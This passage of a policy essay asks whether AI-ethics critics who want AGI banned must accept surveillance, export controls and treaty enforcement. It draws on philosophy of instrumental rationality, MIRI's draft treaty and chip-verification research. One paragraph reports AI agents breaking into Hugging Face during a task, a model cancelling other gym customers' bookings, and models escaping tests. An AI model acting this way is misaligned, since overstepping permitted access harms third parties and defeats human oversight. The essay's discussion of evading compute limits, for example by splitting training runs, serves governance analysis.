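The fourth line of the argument echoes Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within their power, so far as reason governs them. Niko Kolodny and John Brunero give a more exact version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Let E be an end and M a means. A person is instrumentally incoherent if, at one and the same time, she

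- intends E,
- believes that she will achieve E only if she now intends M, and
- does not intend M.

This is a demanding definition, and several of its details help the critics.

The belief has to be the person's own. Kolodny and Brunero describe someone who intends to drink a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and mixes it with tonic. This person is making a terrible mistake but is perfectly coherent. Similarly, a critic who thinks labor inspectors could enforce a ban on AGI may be badly wrong without being inconsistent. The second premise is a claim about the world, but to support the conclusion, it has to be a claim about what the critics believe. Most of them have said little in public about what enforcing a ban would require.

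The definition also requires the person to believe that she must intend the means *now*. A new graduate student who wants a doctorate doesn't need to intend to file the final paperwork yet, because she can trust herself to do it when the time comes. A critic could likewise support a ban this year and leave verification to later negotiations. But legislators are less trustworthy than the student. Leicht predicts they would pass the popular part before an election and put off the rest.

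Third, a person can intend an end without intending its side effects. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain she knows it will cause, because the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. Similarly, suppose a critic expects American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese data centers whatever anyone in AI ethics thinks. She can want a treaty without campaigning for the surveillance. Her position is coherent, but she would be relying on work she condemns, and it would be fair to ask her about that.

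Finally, people often hope for things they do not strictly intend. Kolodny and Brunero imagine someone who believes he will get to an appointment on time only if he steals a neighbor's car, though he sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. If he refuses to steal the car and starts pedaling, arriving on time is perhaps still his aim but no longer his intention. Most campaigners are in a similar position, because they cannot enact a ban themselves and may pursue one by methods they expect to fail.

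For these reasons, strict incoherence is rare. The charge of inconsistency still has some value, because a person who keeps a goal without a workable way to reach it has a bad plan.

### What someone should give up

Even a real case of incoherence leaves open what the person should change. Philosophers distinguish two ways of stating the requirement, which differ in how much the word "ought" covers:

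- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that M is necessary, then you ought to intend M.
- Wide scope: you ought to see to it that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary, you intend M.

The difference clearly matters when the means is terrible. Kolodny and Brunero use the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, he ought to intend the killing. The wide reading, which the philosopher John Broome did much to develop, requires only that he intend the killing, give up his intention to stay in power or give up the belief that he needs to kill anyone.

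A critic in the same kind of conflict could accept security enforcement, stop asking for a binding limit, or conclude that the limit does not need such enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* notes that these options may not be equally rational. Dropping the belief that the limit needs security enforcement seems worst, presumably because beliefs should be based on evidence. It would be wishful thinking for a critic to decide that civilian inspectors would be enough simply because she dislikes the alternative, but not if she decided it after studying how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission works.

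Inconsistency alone therefore refutes neither the demand for a limit nor the distrust of security agencies. Way observes in *Instrumental Rationality* that if taking the means to one of your ends would be wicked or crazy, you ought not to take them. Terrible means can even count against the end. Kolodny and Brunero imagine a college that can improve its policy only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. The need to kill him is a strong reason to leave the policy alone.

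People with opposite politics can therefore accept the same four lines. Yudkowsky and Soares could use them to argue that critics should accept enforcement. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing AI development in the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, thought a successful treaty would involve some degree of global tyranny. She could use the same lines to argue that critics should give up the ban. The argument gives critics a reason to change their position, but it doesn't establish which of these changes they should make.

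### Double standards

A person applies a double standard when she treats two cases differently without a relevant difference between them. She can do this without refusing to serve any of her ends, so the accusation of a double standard does not depend on the first premise.

Scott Alexander made such an accusation in July 2026 while defending Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly by tracking chips. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspection. Several people called this Orwellian. Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the United States already regulates makers and sellers of Xanax in much the same way, and that his bank knows where he bought a $9.99 sandwich. He added that the Trump administration had imposed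 rules in January requiring chip makers to investigate their customers, and that as far as he knew, none of Plan A's detractors had said anything about those rules.

Alexander is probably right that people notice intrusions more in ambitious new plans than in dull existing rules. But he names no one who approves of the bank's monitoring and condemns the chip inspections, and silence about an obscure regulation is weak evidence of approval. Plan A would also give a foreign government a power that drug regulation does not, since it would eventually put software in the chips that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

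Alexander is not targeting the AI-ethics critics in particular. To fairly charge one of them with inconsistency, an accuser would need to quote the same critic taking conflicting positions, such as praising export controls on spyware and then calling all export controls illegitimate.

### How a group can be inconsistent when its members are not

People who make this charge usually quote different critics for each position. One critic demands a halt, another condemns chip tracking, and the accuser attributes both positions to "the critics." *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) explains why this is a mistake.

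In one example, three judges decide a contract case. The law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge finds a contract but no breach, the second finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach, yet two think the defendant is not liable. Every judge has reasoned correctly, but the majority opinions on the three questions are inconsistent.

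The same thing can happen among critics of AI. Let P be "stop AGI by law" and Q be "accept security enforcement". Three imaginary critics hold these views:

| | P: stop AGI by law | P requires Q | Q: accept security enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A wants a legal ban on AGI and accepts the security enforcement that A thinks it would require. B wants a ban but rejects security enforcement, and thinks ordinary civilian regulators could enforce the ban. C agrees with A about what a ban would require but rejects security enforcement, so C does not want a ban. Each of the three is consistent, but a majority wants a ban, a majority thinks a ban requires security enforcement, and a majority rejects security enforcement.

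List and Pettit also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group opinions if it must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give every member the same weight and treat every proposition by the same rule.

A loose tradition such as AI ethics takes no votes and issues no joint platform, so nobody is responsible for making its opinions consistent. An organization, however, has a record that limits what it can coherently say next. List and Pettit describe a party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense, and that must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Similarly, if the AI Now Institute officially called for a ban on AGI in one report and rejected every way of enforcing a ban in another, it would owe the public an explanation, even if different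 employees had written the two reports.

The table also gives a more worrying reading of Leicht's prediction. A legislature that voted separately on a ban and on the means of enforcing it could pass the first and defeat the second, even though every member had voted sensibly, leaving the country with an unenforceable ban that few people intended. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to his essay, offers some reassurance. It predicts that the American national security establishment would oppose a unilateral pause so strongly that the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international one.

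### Three ends that people confuse

The first premise has to be true of particular people. Whether it is depends on what they want to end.

Some critics, like Gebru and Torres, want researchers to stop treating AGI as their goal. Scientists can pursue this through hiring, funding, peer review and argument, without inspectors. But these methods don't bind investors, and the people with the most money may not be listening. When Justin Hendrix interviewed some of Blili-Hamelin's coauthors for Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, he reminded them that the investor Masayoshi Son had promised Trump at the White House that AGI would arrive within the president's term.

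Other critics want to curb the companies, whatever those companies are trying to build. Catherine Bracy's organization TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights, consumer and privacy groups seeking rules on AI in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy describes an agenda of restraining corporate power and protecting workers. A state can pursue that agenda through its own courts and agencies and make real progress even if China does nothing. Myers West's call for real liability is a similar demand.

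A third goal is a ban on development, which could mean two very different policies. A commenter on *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes an American law against deliberately trying to create AGI from a policy that stops such research everywhere, even inside intelligence agencies. The commenter compares the first to the old American controls on strong encryption, which arguably made exporting the software illegal, but it got out of the country anyway.

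Only the worldwide policy clearly needs everything listed in the second premise. A domestic law against openly pursuing AGI would need investigators and courts, and it would probably slow down companies that have to advertise their aims to investors. It would do much less to slow down secret or foreign projects.

Someone can easily want one of these things without the others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry who stands outside the AI-ethics tradition, is an example. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause of several years may be necessary. But when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, Marcus (2026) opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* because he thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. An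 accuser who inferred from his support for strong regulation that he also supported the ban would be wrong.

The first premise is true of few critics, judging by their recorded statements. Torres comes closest, while neither Gebru nor the AI Now Institute has asked for a legal ban. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against critics who join the campaign for a ban and much weaker against the tradition as a whole.

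### The reply that superintelligence is impossible

Bender and Hanna can reject the first premise more directly, by arguing that a law to stop superintelligence is unnecessary because nobody can build it. Much of the 2026 dispute over Kagan-Kans's essay was about whether the left can keep making this argument.

Kagan-Kans traces the view to Bender's work in linguistics. A language model learns from the form of text, that is, from which words appear together. Bender infers that this training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because meaning connects words to things outside the text. Kagan-Kans notes in *Transformer* that "in principle" implies no improvement in the models could count against the claim. He thinks left-wing magazines have mistaken a philosophical position for a measurement of what the models can do. *N+1*, for example, predicted in the fall of 2025 that progress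 would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out.

That criticism is fair, but two of his other points are weaker. He calls it "practically Cubist" to say both that AI cannot do people's jobs and that bosses are using it to replace them, but both can be true, since a publisher can fire its translators and sell worse translations. It also doesn't follow that nothing needs doing if AI is fake. Governments ban the sale of fake medicines because they are fake, and Bender and Hanna could want strict rules for AI on the same grounds.

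Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans about the politics, although she found a rebuttal by the technology writer Brian Merchant, who argued that the left is already leading the opposition to AI, partly persuasive. She thinks it makes no political difference whether AGI is near, since AI is already changing society. That is a good answer for someone who wants to curb companies but a poor one for someone deciding whether to support a ban, because the case for accepting intrusive enforcement depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

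The argument grew sharper after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Leigh Phillips reviewed the left's reactions in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). The British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Nathan Robinson, a magazine publisher, asked how AI could kill literally everyone. Others on the left use the word "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that helps technology companies by exaggerating what their products can do.

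Phillips concedes that the industry had earned this suspicion with cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but replies that a danger can be real even after false alarms. The break-in is a weak answer to Robinson's question, since breaking into a software company falls far short of human extinction. But a government does not need an argument about extinction to restrict systems that attack other companies' computers against instructions.

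By the autumn of 2026, the evidence about capabilities was hard to reconcile with the view of AI as glorified autocomplete. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* reports that the agents in the July episode were given a cybersecurity task with no answer and broke into Hugging Face to look for one. The same post describes an Australian man who asked an Anthropic model to book him a place at the gym. The model found a gap in the booking system and began removing other customers from their reservations. Jacobin reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that some of their models had escaped from tests. Even if these systems understand nothing about computer security, they can do much of what people assumed required understanding, and their lack of understanding doesn't protect anyone from what they might do next.

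The critics are still right about some of the defects of language models. The models invent facts and citations, a complaint Jacobin draws from *The AI Con*. A model that can break into a company's servers may be of little use to a lawyer who needs accurate references.

It is therefore reasonable to doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon. But Bender says it will never arrive, which is a far stronger claim than saying it will take another decade or two. The past year has made her claim look much less plausible.

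The claim is also narrower than it seems, because AGI might be possible even if superintelligence is not, particularly under the economic definitions of AGI that OpenAI uses.

### What the reply costs a critic who wants AGI stopped

Someone who believes AGI is impossible can still want to stop people from trying to build it, because the attempt uses electricity, water, underpaid labor and other people's writing whether or not it succeeds. Defenders of this position rarely mention that it also makes enforcement much easier. If AGI is impossible, a foreign laboratory that evades the ban will waste its money and do most of its damage locally. A domestic law that some developers evade would then achieve most of what the critic wants, without a treaty or an intelligence service.

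But the critic has given up the danger of AGI itself as a reason for the ban, and her other reasons may not justify it. The One Thousand Means post, *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, suggests that a national laboratory could pay data workers a living wage, compensate people for their intellectual property, run on clean power and build only where the affected towns consent. Such a laboratory would meet most of her objections to how companies pursue AGI while continuing to develop frontier AI. If those were her only objections and she still wanted to shut the laboratory down, she would need an objection to the technology itself.

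She would also need to be very confident that AGI is impossible before rejecting stronger enforcement on the ground that a leaky ban is good enough, because such a ban could be disastrous if she is wrong. Someone who saw even a one in twenty chance of a dangerous system would have to weigh that chance against the harm the enforcement would do.

Gebru's argument about testing is a better foundation because it does not depend on a forecast. If nobody can test a system that is meant to do everything, that is a reason not to build one, however capable it turns out to be. This applies to the publicly owned laboratory as much as to OpenAI. But a system that is unsafe because it works unpredictably can, like other software, do harm across borders. A critic who wants the law to stop AGI for this reason can no longer dismiss a foreign laboratory as a waste of money. She needs to explain how a government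 would find out about the laboratory and what it could do in response.

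## What a limit on AI development needs in order to hold

The second premise treats monitoring, export controls and treaty enforcement as a single package. How much of this a limit needs depends mostly on whom it covers. A law that binds only a few American companies needs much less than a treaty with China, and a ban that also covers anyone with a rack of AI chips needs more than either.

Every limit involves the same five tasks. Lawmakers have to define the forbidden act clearly enough for an inspector to recognize it. Officials then have to detect breaches, attribute each one to a company or government, and respond in a way that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. They also have to stop the work from moving to a country that permits it.

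### A national ban on a few known firms

If the United States forbade its leading AI companies to train more capable models, violations would be fairly easy to detect. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that so few firms build frontier models that laws can provide for monitoring them without greatly expanding the state's capabilities. Violations would also be fairly easy to attribute, since the government would already know who ran the data centers.

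Defining the offense is harder. Most proposals apply a threshold to each model, which Ball thinks is a mistake. Companies now train finished language models further to reason through problems, and thresholds written before this technique would have missed some of the best models. Companies also change their models almost weekly, so it is unclear where one model ends and the next begins. Ball would regulate the company instead, including the models it uses only internally. He wants oversight rather than a ban, but a ban could take the same approach by forbidding the largest developers to train any new general-purpose model without permission. Inspectors could enforce this without counting operations.

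Enforcing a limit would require access to the companies' records, which regulators have mostly done without. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Biden's 2023 order also set a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) notes that both relied on figures the companies reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with about 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are doing. At a known company, an employee willing to talk would probably be more useful than the software.

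The response could also be ordinary fines, court orders and prosecution of executives. A country can even forbid its own companies to do the work abroad, as American law forbids them to bribe foreign officials, but it cannot bind a foreign rival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

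So a national ban needs monitoring, which civilian inspectors can do. The ban needs no treaty, and it needs export controls only if its supporters also want to slow down other countries. The second premise is therefore mostly false for a critic who wants to curb American companies. This does little to help a critic who wants nobody to build AGI, because a six-month ban is too short for that goal.

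### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI published the most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that in advance, so the draft relies on the number of operations used in training:

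- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty forbids training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was already public, took about three times as many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs permission. It must disclose its code and data and use only approved techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

A separate limit of 10²³ covers further training of models that existed before the treaty, since many of these are already on the internet and nobody can withdraw them. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. It also allows exceptions for specialized systems such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Many of the small, well-scoped systems that Gebru favors would probably need no permission.

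To detect violations, the coalition would keep a register of chips. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until officials oversaw its destruction.

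The number 16 comes from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just too small to register could therefore do a week's worth of unapproved training, but would need about two years to reach the forbidden level.

Finding the clusters is the difficult part. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They would use sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, along with police and intelligence agencies. The draft provides for satellite, cyber and signals intelligence. Inspecting a declared site could be nearly as open as inspecting a nuclear plant, but looking for undeclared sites would involve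 the agencies the critics distrust.

It would be hard to leave those agencies out. Under the draft, each government is responsible for all training within its borders, which makes violations by companies easier to attribute. But a government might break the rules itself, and its own inspectors would be no help then, so the United States and China would each keep looking for the other's secret projects.

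Responses begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, countries could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which seems to include sabotage and perhaps military force. One reason to gather chips in declared facilities is that other countries could then disable them more easily.

To stop the work moving abroad, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. They could do this because a few companies control the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Members could normally buy chips from one another, which would give other countries a reason to join. But selling chip-making machines, even to a member, would need the consent of every country on the treaty's executive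 council.

The second premise holds in full for a treaty like this one, which needs monitoring and export controls, and some of the monitoring has to be secret. A critic could support inspections without supporting spying, but would then have to accept a higher risk that one side was cheating. Governments that distrust each other might not sign on those terms.

The critics would also have good reason to dislike who runs it. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the executive council, and each could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying it reflects who has the power. But the critics object to a few corporations deciding everyone's future, and handing the decision to two governments is only a partial improvement.

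### What chips can report about themselves

It would be less intrusive if the chips did the inspecting. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms that policy papers had proposed and rated how close each was to working. Several have versions at different stages. The main examples are these:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of power use, physical inspection, export controls |
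| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Counters on the chip that record operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only when several governments approve it |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. A tamper-resistant operation counter might take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. Governments can require such counters only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one.

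Immature verification hardware makes a treaty more intrusive and more expensive, but not impossible. Ansari also counts physical inspection among the core tools of treaty verification, and it is available today. MIRI's draft starts with inspectors at the data centers because the chips' own reporting can't yet be trusted. Under the draft, a facility has to switch its chips off if their use can't be verified.

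The hardware does not have to be perfect either. A state with a good laboratory could probably open a chip and defeat its counter, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari therefore proposes chips that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors could look for later. A back door inserted at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

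Much of what Ansari writes about privacy supports the critics. Monitoring computing reveals what customers are doing with it, including trade secrets, and a corrupt government could misuse a chip registry. Large AI companies might also capture the regulator and use it against academic or open-source competitors. Remote off-switches would give the countries that control chip production, above all the United States, power over everyone who imports chips. Ansari thinks better engineering cannot remove these conflicts and writes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension."

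Engineering could still reduce them. Some chips contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove a fact about a computation without revealing the rest. In principle, a company could use one to show that it had stayed under a limit while keeping its model and data secret. But the versions Ansari reviewed worked on only one AI chip at a time, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Since the technology that would protect privacy best isn't ready, a treaty signed soon would have to depend more on rules about what inspectors may copy and whom they may tell.

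### Export controls and chip location

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts the equipment for making them. The controls work reasonably well at the point of sale, but a buyer in a third country can then resell the chips, and no one can tell from the license where they went.

Location checks are meant to close this gap. A server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow the location further. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

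In early December 2026, American law did not yet require this. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anyone had illegally diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods. Location signals are one option and "periodic" audits are another. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

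The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, though Ansari's rating of the software method gives Foster's account some support.

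The bill is one of three on chip exports that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on December 3. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The government still permits sales of the older H200 case by case. Unlike the three bills, the November rule on remote access to chips is already in force.

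These export controls leave much to the discretion of the administration in office, so a limit that depends on them is only as firm as the administration's willingness to refuse profitable sales. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms while investigators examined whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted, and that documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

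They also have a different purpose from the controls in MIRI's draft. The American rules are meant to keep China behind while American companies train whatever they like. The draft would let China buy chips on the same terms as any other member if it accepted the same limits. A critic can consistently oppose the American rules and accept the draft's controls. Her opposition to the current rules doesn't show that she rejects the means of enforcing a ban, since those rules don't enforce a ban on anyone in the United States.

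### Falling thresholds

Any rule based on counting operations gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can achieve the same results with less computing. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a threshold T has to fall to T/gᵗ after t years to cover models of the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that g is about six. MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of three.

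The table starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and shows how many H100s would reach it in 90 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Years after the rule | Threshold, sixfold progress | H100s needed | Threshold, threefold progress | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |
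| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |

At 2025 prices, 13,000 H100s cost about $400 million, so at first the government would have to watch a small number of very rich organizations. After three years of sixfold annual progress, 60 H100s would be enough to break the rule, and those cost a little under $2 million. A startup, a university department or a trading firm could afford that, and MIRI expects a cluster of that size to be quite difficult to find.

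This is still far from monitoring everyone, because ordinary households don't own two million dollars' worth of specialized chips. But after six years of sixfold annual progress, a single H100 could do the forbidden training in 25 days. With threefold annual progress, it would still take 18 H100s 90 days. Whether enforcement reaches individuals within six years depends heavily on this growth rate, which nobody knows precisely. Newer chips will also be faster than the H100.

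A limit that starts at 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If a law had banned training above 10²⁶ operations from the start of the year, it would still have allowed them.

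Kaplan added that public estimates of how much computing the models took had typically been too high. An outside regulator using such estimates could have accused Anthropic of breaking a rule it had obeyed. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on estimating computing from outside the company. It matters less for a ban on known firms, because inspectors can read the company's records and the law need not depend on a threshold.

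A fixed threshold also burdens more companies over time. Ball points out that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so the rule comes to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If the threshold stays at 10²⁶, it will also miss more and more of the models it was supposed to stop.

A ban might slow progress. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers who cannot run large experiments will probably find fewer improvements. But a government could not count on this, because the most useful discoveries come irregularly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like that could lower the threshold by more than a row of the table at once.

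### Small developers and the risk of tyranny

A ban that has to cover small developers is hard to enforce at nearly every step. Developers can split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part looks harmless. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. Startups have also used computers spread across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Those models were well behind the frontier, but closing one building would not have stopped their training.

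Small developers can also build on other people's work. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally. In distillation, a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can gain much of the large model's ability while staying under the threshold. Detection and attribution would then require the government to know where a model came from, as well as how many operations went into it.

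Opponents of a pause think this would have terrible results, as in Belrose's warning of global tyranny. In the same 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett opposed an indefinite pause for a related reason. He argued that enforcing it would require a powerful worldwide authority, and that the controls would have to grow stricter as progress put advanced AI within reach of more people.

The arithmetic supports Barnett on the direction, and Scher and colleagues largely agree with him. They write that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they say it would not be morally desirable to try. They propose stopping the improvement by forbidding research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

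That would keep the number of monitored machines down, but governments would have to monitor researchers instead. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. This would affect far fewer people than watching every computer, but it would be more intrusive for each of them, because inspectors would have to ask what a person is working on, and perhaps whom she has told, rather than what a company's machines are doing.

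The number of people would also matter less if AI systems could do the research. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code, so such automation is no longer a remote possibility.

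The objection that enforcement would be tyranny applies much more strongly to a long global halt than to a short one, and hardly at all to a national law against a few companies. Tyranny is too strong a word for registering clusters that cost half a million dollars. The worry is more reasonable when a field of research is banned worldwide for decades, which is how long MIRI thinks its treaty might be needed.

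Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse of the treaty by giving officials narrow powers, sharing control between countries and requiring transparency. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people.

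These replies will do little to persuade the AI-ethics critics. Bender thinks superintelligence is impossible, so in her view the treaty would create a real danger of oppression to prevent something that cannot happen. People who have spent years opposing American surveillance are also unlikely to be reassured by the fact that it exists. Torres, who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, has more reason to accept the comparison.

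The second premise is most accurate for a ban that reaches small developers, and if anything it understates what such a ban needs. The ban needs monitoring that grows over time and a treaty that covers nearly every country. Export controls would help, but less each year, because a few dozen chips are easier to smuggle than ten thousand and many chips are already abroad. The ban probably also needs limits on research, which the premise does not mention.

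This makes Gebru's argument difficult to turn into law. Her objection covers small chatbots too, so a ban on training any system that lacks a defined purpose would have to reach small developers from the first day, not just once thresholds fell. But she could instead support a law against selling or deploying a general-purpose system that nobody has adequately tested. Sellers have to find customers, so a consumer regulator could find the sellers. People could still build such systems in private, but the government would not have to look for them.

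## What earlier treaties show about inspection and compliance

Governments have used treaties to ban biological weapons, chemical weapons, ozone-destroying gases and landmines, which companies and armies wanted to keep making. These treaties have very different ways of checking compliance, but none has its own intelligence agency. Their records give some idea of how well a ban on AI development could work without one.

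### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it provides for no inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention with a program that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Many of the staff worked at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but couldn't prove it. Western governments understood the size of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who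 ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

Because the treaty provided no inspectors, intelligence agencies were almost the only ones looking for cheating, and for most of those 17 years they missed the scale of what was going on. A critic who dislikes secret monitoring therefore has a good reason to want open inspections, because without them any judgment about cheating rests on evidence that these agencies are reluctant to publish.

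Inspectors might not have done much better, since the equipment that grows anthrax for weapons can also make vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy a culture within hours. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system anyway. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. AI companies would probably make the same argument about trade secrets.

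### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created a civilian inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments have declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students at a model UN conference. OPCW inspectors verified that all of these weapons were destroyed. The United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared weapons, in July 2023.

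The convention's approach to definitions could be useful for AI. It bans any chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears on a list. The lists and quantities mainly determine what companies must report and where inspectors may go. The MIRI draft instead makes crossing a threshold the offense, so if the threshold were set too high, some dangerous work would be legal.

Most of the inspectors' routine work is in private industry. Companies must declare a plant if it made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year but reduced this to 200 for both 2024 and 2025. Diplomat Magazine reported that the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection on the same day as three others, and that inspectors found all four plants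 in compliance. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection. At the current rate, an average site would be inspected about once in 25 years, so the system depends heavily on companies making honest declarations.

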